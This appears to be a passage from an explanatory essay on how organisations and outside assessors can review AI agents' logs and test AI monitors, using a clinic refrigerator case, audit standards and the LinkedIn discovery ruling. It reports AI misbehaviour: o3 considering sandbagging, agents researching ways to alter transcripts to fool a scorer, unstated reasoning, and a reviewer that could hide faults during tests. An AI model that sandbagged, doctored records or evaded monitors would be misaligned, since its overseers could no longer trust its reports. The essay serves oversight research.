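|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log (2026) | 67% | 46% | 50% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5, map and backward search (2026) | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |

Most of the improvement in finding the right step came from the better model, and the map added another seven to nine points. On short logs, the full method came within three steps of the right one 84% of the time, but a window of that size can cover seven steps of a ten-step log. The result on long logs matters more because real transcripts may have thousands of steps, and the method still gets more than two out of three long logs wrong.

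*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39% on long logs for Claude Opus 4.8 with a simple prompt. The paper's percentages correspond to a test on only 28 logs, so the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 58%, and the result isn't clearly better than the 29% in the table.

Higher scores on other benchmarks may be misleading. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program on the words in each step. The program found the decisive step in 91% of failures that researchers had caused by injecting an error, but in only 27% of natural failures on another benchmark.

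*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a likely explanation, which is that injected errors leave traces in the text that have little to do with the mistake itself. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the injected error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignored what the reasoning said. In a test with both kinds of failure, a program that read one step at a time found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones. For this reason, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares every method with fixed guesses, such as always blaming the last step, and counts only the improvement over the best of them.

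Missing records are another cause of errors. Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not the inputs it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably settle at least 21% of its cases from these logs. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records. Removing the inputs and the system description lowered accuracy in identifying the step responsible for the failure from 30% to 17%, and in identifying the agent responsible from 66% to 54%.

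Chen and colleagues also define responsibility differently. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they blame the later agent, because the team could still have recovered until then. In the refrigerator purchase, the buying agent is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition because it sent a false message. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, responsibility depends on whether the budget agent was supposed to check suppliers or only the sum. If the clinics never decided that, a model can't determine it from the transcript.

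A method that is often wrong about single cases may still be useful for counting how many failures each agent causes. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in one team. This is weak evidence, because the team had few agents and always blaming the web-browsing agent would have given the same answer. Still, the clinics could reasonably use such counts to choose which agent to inspect first. In individual cases, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping a person responsible for any causal judgment with serious consequences.

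### Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

The quickest way to find out why an agent did something is to read the reasoning it wrote beforehand, which can reveal things its actions don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose in a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. Its answers alone would not have shown that it had considered this.

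Written reasoning also helps locate mistakes. Xu and Gao asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 to find the faulty step in the 311 runs with injected errors. The models were right 56% to 59% of the time with the agent's reasoning, and 11% to 15% without it. The test doesn't show that the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. Also, the researchers caused the errors with an extra instruction, so natural mistakes may be less visible in the reasoning.

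An agent's written reasons may be incomplete. In experiments from 2025, researchers put a hint at an answer into a question. Reasoning models often changed their answer to match the hint but didn't mention it in their written justification. The buying agent might likewise have followed a vendor's rule to prefer Birch and written only about delivery dates.

Zheng and colleagues asked a small, 7-billion-parameter model to identify the faulty step in short logs, and it was right at most 14% of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was right 48% of the time. The activations therefore contained useful information that didn't appear in the model's answer. But the researchers trained the classifier on labelled failures, so it may have used patterns that the model never used.

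Written reasoning is therefore more useful as evidence against an agent than in its favour. If the maintenance agent had written that it would describe the alarm as brief to avoid waking the pharmacist, the clinics would have strong evidence of a deliberate breach. They would still need to check its explanation if it had written that it believed the rule allowed the release. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach to explaining agents' runs to non-technical readers. The inconsistencies it reports are between an agent's behaviour and the evidence in the record.

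Reviewers can test a stated reason by running the decision again with one thing changed. The clinics could give the buying agent the same table with Cole in the first row. If it then chose Cole in 19 runs out of 20, but almost never did with Cole near the bottom, Cole's position in the table probably explained the omission. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, re-running parts of failed tasks raised accuracy on the step only from 30% to 33%. The test also requires the original model and instructions, and it shows what the agent tends to do, which may not explain why it acted as it did on one occasion.

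### Checks a reader can make

The simplest check is to open the entries that a summary cites. This exposes invented events, like the call to the pharmacist, because no entry supports them. But a correct citation shows only that the machine looked at the right document, "not that the right meaning was taken from it", a point Cameron attributes to Maura Grossman.

An AI summary could accurately cite a log entry for its claim that the agent followed procedure, even though the agent wrote that entry itself. Readers should therefore check who wrote each cited entry. An agent's message supports only a claim about what the agent said, so a claim about what happened needs evidence such as a sensor reading or a bank's confirmation.

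Asking for only as many citations as the claim needs also helps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) uses this approach for long programming tasks. Each example identifies one decision by the agent, its effect, and the choice the agent should have left to the user, along with the smallest sufficient set of evidence. For refrigerator 7, entries 1, 2, 4 and 6 are enough, and a person can compare them in a minute. Few people would open all the citations in a list of forty, even though it would look more thorough.

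Better tools for reading transcripts don't necessarily make people better at judging them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites user studies in which an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Clickable citations could easily have the same effect on someone who checks only a few and trusts the rest.

Checking a summary's citations won't show what it left out, so the reader should also ask the model for evidence against it. A good request is "List every entry that conflicts with the claim that the agent followed procedure, and every rule that applied." This gives the model something specific to search for, whereas "Is this summary accurate?" invites it to confirm each sentence. A good answer would put the 30-minute rule next to the 02:45 reading. Some of the evidence will be weak, but a person can dismiss it quickly if each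 item cites an entry. An empty list doesn't show that the agent followed procedure, because the model may have missed the conflict again.

For important cases, a second reader should work from the original records without seeing the first summary. A reader who sees the summary first tends to check what it mentions and may be persuaded by it. Nobody could rule out that this happened to the expert in the opioid study who changed his answers. If two layered summaries each keep a decisive detail 66% of the time and their omissions are independent, at least one will include it 88% of the time.

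Two copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent readers, as the Hugging Face investigators found. A different model makes a better second reader, and a person is better still when the relevant part of the record is short. Each reader should write down what happened, who decided it and on what evidence, and someone should check the record wherever their answers differ. If the second reader for refrigerator 7 were a pharmacist, she would probably first ask how long the vaccines had been warm.

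## Testing whether the AI reviewer can be trusted

A pharmacist can read all seven log entries about refrigerator 7, but nobody can read the clinics' whole archive. If an AI reviewer reports that the rest of the archive is in order, the clinics' director has to decide how much to trust the report.

### Does the problem just move up a level?

The main objection to delegated review is a regress:

1. People can't read all the agents' records, so they can't vouch for the agents' decisions from their own reading.
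2. They have an AI reviewer read the records and report to them.
3. They can rely on its report only if they have grounds to think it is right.
4. To get those grounds, they would have to compare the report with everything the reviewer read, and they already know they can't read that much.
5. If a second AI system makes the comparison for them, they need grounds to trust that system too.

On this view, people who delegate the reading still trust a system they haven't checked, now the reviewer instead of the agents. The worry is plausible. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the analysis agents' reports in the Hugging Face investigation were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

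The fourth step is the weakest, because people rarely check an instrument by repeating all its work. The clinics can trust a thermometer after someone puts it in melting ice and sees that it reads 0°C, without keeping a second thermometer in every refrigerator.

An AI reviewer is easier to test in this way than the agents it reviews. The buying agent has to find suppliers, weigh price against delivery and deal with other agents, while the reviewer might only have to answer one yes-or-no question about a record that no longer changes. Staff can run the reviewer on the same record a hundred times, or move Cole to the top of the table and see whether the answer changes, without buying any refrigerators. Most importantly, they can give it records for which they already know the right answer.

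If those tests work, the regress stops after one step, at a set of cases small enough for people to judge themselves. Fifty cases at ten minutes each take a little over eight hours. For the tests to work, the test cases have to resemble the real ones, the human answers have to be right, and the reviewer has to behave in use as it did in the test. The last condition is harder to meet for an AI reviewer than for a thermometer, because the AI might recognise the test and behave differently.

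### Why a clean report is harder to check

When the monitor reports a fault, the purchasing manager can check it by opening the record. If the monitor reports that none of 50,000 purchases involved a false reason, the manager has no particular record to check.

The value of a clean report therefore depends on how many faults the monitor would have caught. Suppose the director thinks there is a 5% chance that the archive contains a fraud. A monitor reads everything, people check its flags correctly, and they find no fraud. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there is one anyway is:

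0.05 × (1 − recall) ÷ (0.05 × (1 − recall) + 0.95)

Here recall means the chance that the monitor would have caught the fraud.

- With 90% recall, the chance falls from 5% to 0.5%.
- With 50% recall, it falls to 2.6%.
- With 20% recall, it falls to 4.0%.

A clean report from a good monitor is strong evidence that nothing is wrong, but if nobody has tested the monitor, its clean report may be almost no evidence at all. A fraud that has been confirmed is real regardless of which monitor found it.

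Staff can sometimes get around this by asking the monitor for a specific fact instead of a report that it found no problems. For each purchase, the monitor could name the cheapest supplier that met the delivery date and give its row in the database. The manager could check any of those answers in a minute or two, and an ordinary program could check all of them if the table has fixed columns for price and date. This works well for prices and deadlines but badly for deception, because nobody can list in advance everything an honest agent would have written.

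### Planted cases

The most direct test of recall is to insert records with known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. If it finds 48 of 50, its estimated recall is 96%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 99%.

That interval accounts for luck, but not for kinds of fault that nobody planted. Suppose 40 of the clinics' planted cases were false claims about delivery dates, 10 were false claims about prices, and both misses were about prices. Recall on prices would then be 8 out of 10, with an interval of roughly 49% to 94%. If the clinics had planted only claims about delivery dates, they might have reported 100% recall and missed the weakness on prices. Either way, the test would not measure how well the reviewer catches split orders or payments to a fraudster.

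Planted faults can also be easier to find than real ones, as the tests with injected errors showed. One remedy is to plant pairs of records that differ only in the fault. In one version of the refrigerator purchase, Cole delivers in February and the buying agent's message about Birch is false. In the other, Cole delivers in April and the same message is true. If the monitor flags 48 of the 50 faulty versions but also 45 of the 50 clean ones, its 96% recall is little evidence that it can detect the fault.

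OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. GovAI finds that outsiders still can't judge the companies' monitoring from the published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of them pass the later filters and reach a person.

The difference could be large. Suppose a company's monitor reads 90% of transcripts and flags 95% of the faulty ones it reads. Later filters keep half of those flags, and people recognise 80% of the faults that reach them. The share of faults that the company catches is then:

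0.90 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.34, or 34%

The company could truthfully publish the 95%. To learn the 34%, it would have to plant test cases among the agents' ordinary transcripts at the start of the review process and count how many a person eventually escalated. GovAI asks companies to report most of the figures in this calculation, along with how long detection takes. It adds that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

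Real incidents make better test cases than invented ones, but most organisations will have few of them. If an incident became public, the reviewer's training data may also include descriptions of it. The clinics could take a real transcript and change the names, amounts and wording, though each change makes the case a little less like the original.

### Rereading what the reviewer passed over

People can also reread a random sample of the records that the reviewer didn't flag. Unlike planted cases, these records contain what the agents really did, so they can include faults that nobody thought of. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, a rare fault will probably not appear in any sample small enough for people to read. People can also misjudge what they read, which is why a review with 64% recall reported 100%.

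A supplementary test that takes less work is to start from problems discovered in other ways, such as through a supplier's complaint or a payment that the bank queried, and check whether the reviewer had flagged them. OpenAI, for example, reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI replies that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. That seems right, although a bad result would have been very informative, because a monitor that missed cases its own users had noticed would plainly not be ready.

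### How much a second model adds

Many organisations will want a second model to read what the first one read. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share each model misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

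| Correlation | Faults both models miss | Of 100 faults the first model missed, the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second model still cuts missed faults by nearly half, but anyone who assumed independence would think it had cut them by nine-tenths.

Correlation also makes a popular estimate of the number of faults too low, and the error grows as the correlation gets stronger. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. A reviewer can do the same with two monitors by multiplying their fault counts and dividing by the number of faults both found. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each monitor finds 900. If their misses are independent, they will have about 810 in common, and the estimate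 is 900 × 900 ÷ 810, which is 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, they will have about 855 in common, and the estimate is about 947. Between them the monitors have found 945 faults, so the reviewer would conclude that only about two are left, when there are really 55.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that language models' errors are strongly correlated:

- *Multiple-choice questions.* *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they agreed substantially even when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.
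- *Colombian law.* In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- *Forecasting.* *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.
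- *Difficult science questions.* *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all failed 6 of 46 questions. The models tended to be highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was too small to show reliably how often this happens.

None of these studies tested monitors on agents' transcripts, so their figures should not go straight into the formula. The forecasting correlations are especially hard to transfer, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Multiple-choice questions also include wrong answers written to be tempting, though a misleading message from an agent can be tempting too and may fool several models for the same reason.

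In the vote on Colombian law, at least one model had the right answer in nearly every case, but the other models outvoted it. An organisation that combines AI reviewers shouldn't let a vote overrule a single model's flag when a miss could be disastrous.

A weaker second reviewer that makes different mistakes from the first may be more useful than a stronger one that makes similar mistakes. If the first reviewer misses 10% of faults, adding a model that independently misses 20% would leave 2% missed by both. Adding a stronger model that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, would leave 5.5%. A plain program that compares the transcripts with the bank statement might be the most useful second reviewer because it can't be persuaded, though it can find only the faults that show up in the payments.

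To measure the correlation, the clinics could run both monitors on the same known cases and count how many both miss. They would need a lot of cases. Among 1,000, they would expect about 10 shared misses if the errors were independent and 55 if the correlation were 0.5. Among 50, they would expect about one and three, and chance could easily reverse that difference.

### Models that judge their own work

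A company may have a model check work by another copy of the same model, or even its own work from a few steps earlier. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The monitor more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when the conversation showed them as something it had just done than when a user presented the same actions in a new conversation.

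Telling a monitor that an action came from the same model did not by itself make it more lenient. How the action was presented mattered more than which model had produced it. This is encouraging for after-the-fact review, because software can easily start a new conversation and present the transcript as an outside document. The finding is more worrying for agents that approve their own steps as they go, so the clinics shouldn't treat the buying agent's assurance that it has double-checked an order as a second opinion.

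The result also casts doubt on some published tests. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers often test monitors on fixed examples that the monitors didn't produce themselves. A monitor that does well on these examples may do worse when judging what it has just done. Planted cases should therefore reach the monitor in the same form as real ones.

A fresh conversation removes only this bias. Two copies of a model still tend to overlook the same things, and GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the agents in the Hugging Face transcripts even though it read them afterwards.

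### Reviewers that mislead on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer's mistakes are unintentional. If the reviewer had its own reasons to hide something, the comparison with a thermometer would fail, because the reviewer could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The Hugging Face investigators faced this possibility when they used a model that had taken part in the attack.

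Fifty planted cases give little protection against a reviewer that deliberately conceals faults. If it found every fault but concealed one in a thousand, it would have a 95% chance of passing the test (0.999 to the power of 50), even if it couldn't tell which cases were planted. The same miss rate would be excellent in a reviewer that was only careless, because it would probably miss something minor, whereas a deceptive reviewer would choose to conceal the fault that mattered most.

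The reviewer might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Rerunning the reviewer wouldn't reveal the problem, since it could give the same false answer every time. There is no public evidence that a deployed monitor has done this, but a clean test record wouldn't rule it out.

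An agent that expects an AI reader can also mislead an honest reviewer. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face researched ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to see how they had got their answers. Developers report that monitoring gets weaker when a model or a tester is actively trying to defeat it. A reviewer's recall on ordinary faults is therefore best read as an upper limit on its recall for faults that an agent wants to hide.

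Several precautions make deliberate deception harder:

- People, or a simple random-number program, should choose the records for human rereading. If the reviewer chooses them, it can steer people away from what it wants to hide.
- The reviewer shouldn't be able to contact the agents it reviews or change their records.
- At least one reviewer should come from a different developer. This doesn't make collusion impossible, but it removes the most obvious reason for two models to share a purpose.
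- For important decisions, staff can have the reviewer judge the record with and without the agent's own commentary. If the verdict changes from "faulty" to "acceptable" only when the agent's explanation is there, a person should read the explanation.

Monitors find many mistakes through the agent's written reasoning and would miss them without it, so the version without commentary can only supplement the full record. None of these measures can show that a reviewer is honest, but they reduce the number of records for which its honesty is the only protection.

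### What auditors must establish before they rely on others

Financial auditors have an established way of relying on work they didn't do. When an external auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts, the company's internal auditors have often already tested many of the same payments and controls. The external auditor may use that work only under certain conditions.

In the United States, a standard called AS 2605 sets the conditions. According to the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, an external auditor who wants to use internal auditors' work should assess their competence and objectivity. Competence includes their training, methods and the quality of their written work. For objectivity, the external auditor looks at whom the internal auditors report to, whether they can go directly to the board, and whether any of them audits a department where they recently worked.

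The external auditor must then test some of the internal auditors' work. They can do this by examining some of the same transactions, or similar ones that the internal auditors didn't examine, and comparing the results. The external auditor has to do more of the work directly when an item is large, risky or a matter of judgment, and remains responsible for the opinion.

These conditions fit an AI reviewer surprisingly well:

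| Condition | What the clinics would ask |
|---|---|
| Competence | How did this version of the monitor, with these instructions, do on known cases like ours? |
| Objectivity | Who chose the monitor, who can change its instructions or filters, and do they answer for the buying agents' results? |
| Repeated work | When people judged some of the same records blind, and some that the monitor didn't flag, how often did they agree with it? |
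| Responsibility | Which person signs the report? |

The monitor's objectivity depends mostly on the people who control it. The purchasing manager could make her department look better by raising the monitor's threshold, so someone outside purchasing should control the settings and log every change.

Unlike an internal auditor, who can lose a career for covering up a fraud, a monitor has nothing similar to lose. A monitor also applies the same blind spot to every record, whereas the people on an internal audit team have different habits. Both differences are reasons to repeat more of a monitor's work than an external auditor would repeat of an internal auditor's. The rule for human auditors, AS 2605, may also need revision. The IIA has asked the American audit regulator to prioritize updating this interim standard from 2003, because internal auditors' own professional rules have changed completely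 since then.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

External auditors can insist on testing the work before they sign. A federal court in California recently considered whether the other side in a lawsuit can insist on anything similar.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking. LinkedIn had to search the files of 19 people for relevant documents. It planned to narrow the files with 25 keyword searches and have Relativity's aiR decide which of the remaining documents were relevant. Human reviewers would check only samples of the documents that the tool accepted and rejected. After the searches, 204,444 documents remained.

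The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword searches, make LinkedIn run the AI tool on all the files, and order it to disclose how well the tool was working. They wanted the disclosure to include estimates of elusion, the error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order she signed on 30 June 2026.

She found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that any of the 25 keyword searches was too narrow. The files of two of the 19 people came to about 800 gigabytes, so running everything through the tool would have been a substantial burden. She told the two sides to discuss the search terms and allowed the plaintiffs to come back to her if they couldn't agree.

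She refused the plaintiffs' request for the performance figures for two reasons, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026). The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, which it had done, and the plaintiffs had not identified a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn handed over. In the passages of the order quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), she treats the request as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched, which courts generally disfavour.

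DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance, but nobody had asked the court to rule on that point. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* adds that the order doesn't bind other courts. It also mentions a more cautious British ruling, *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), in which the tribunal accepted AI that assists human review under rigorous checks.

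There is a reasonable case for the American rule. A company usually knows its own files better than its opponent does, and lawsuits would take longer if each side could demand an audit of the other's search without first showing evidence of a problem. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that a language model is another tool in a process that courts already understand, so it needs no special rules. The lawyers still have to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and the plaintiffs can still look for gaps.

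The objection to the rule is that the plaintiffs have to show that something is missing before they may see the figures that would show whether it is. ComplexDiscovery observes that only the party that holds the documents can measure elusion. The keyword searches make the problem harder, because documents they removed never reached the AI tool, so no sample of the tool's decisions would reveal the loss. Even with access to all the documents, the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study couldn't see a deficiency in their own keyword searches.

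Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on disclosure at the start. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, both sides agreed to hand over their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

AI developers might like a similar rule for their monitors, with outsiders getting performance figures only after pointing to a specific failure. Some of the arguments carry over. Detailed results could contain trade secrets, and a list of the faults a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it. Answering many requests would also take up the time of people who could be reviewing flags.

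But the rule fits LinkedIn much better than it fits AI developers. Plaintiffs at least receive documents they can check for gaps, and a judge can penalise the other side for hiding things. The public receives no transcripts, so the first specific deficiency it sees may be an attack on somebody else's computers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

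The court's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Judges disfavour discovery on discovery partly because how a company searched its files is usually irrelevant to the case. But how often a developer's monitors miss things is a large part of judging whether it can control its agents. Developers should therefore publish overall figures such as those GovAI lists without waiting for a complaint, and let outside assessors see the individual misses in confidence.

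### What outside assessors can see

Assessors who see only flagged records can confirm a company's findings, but they can't test its reports that nothing was wrong. To do that, they need raw transcripts, including ones that no monitor flagged, and they need to choose some of them without the company's help.

METR has asked for roughly this. According to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data after serious incidents. OpenAI has provided some of this. It gave the Hugging Face investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could see the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

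In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that at the end of that month, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor may still not get raw records, and the companies were still negotiating what evaluators could see and publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes October talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over publication. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information and didn't seek approval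 over whole reports.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Records and data the terms mention |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records, for that run |
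| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Test results and supporting data on models' behaviour |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

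METR's terms come closest to what a test of clean reports requires. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed and sets its own priorities, but the agreement covers one training run, not the company's everyday use of agents. METR also took part in a recent stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organizations haven't yet agreed on the scope of a broader one.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm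 something. Being able to describe these gaps is important because it lets readers tell a clean report from an incomplete one.

Critics say outside assessors have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Outsiders often learn which transcripts to ask for by talking to staff. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations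 of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Anthropic chose Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An external auditor applying the objectivity test would also ask about such business ties, however good Faculty's work turns out to be.

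For now, the law does little to give outsiders access to agents' records. Article 21 of the EU's AI Act will let authorities demand a high-risk system's automatic logs once the postponed duties take effect. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to a model, including its source code. Neither article gives outside researchers a right to read agents' transcripts on their own initiative. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

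A lawsuit could make the records available sooner. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches discovery, the state can ask for transcripts and the monitors' miss rates as evidence about the claim itself. OpenAI would then struggle to use *Schulte* to withhold those figures.
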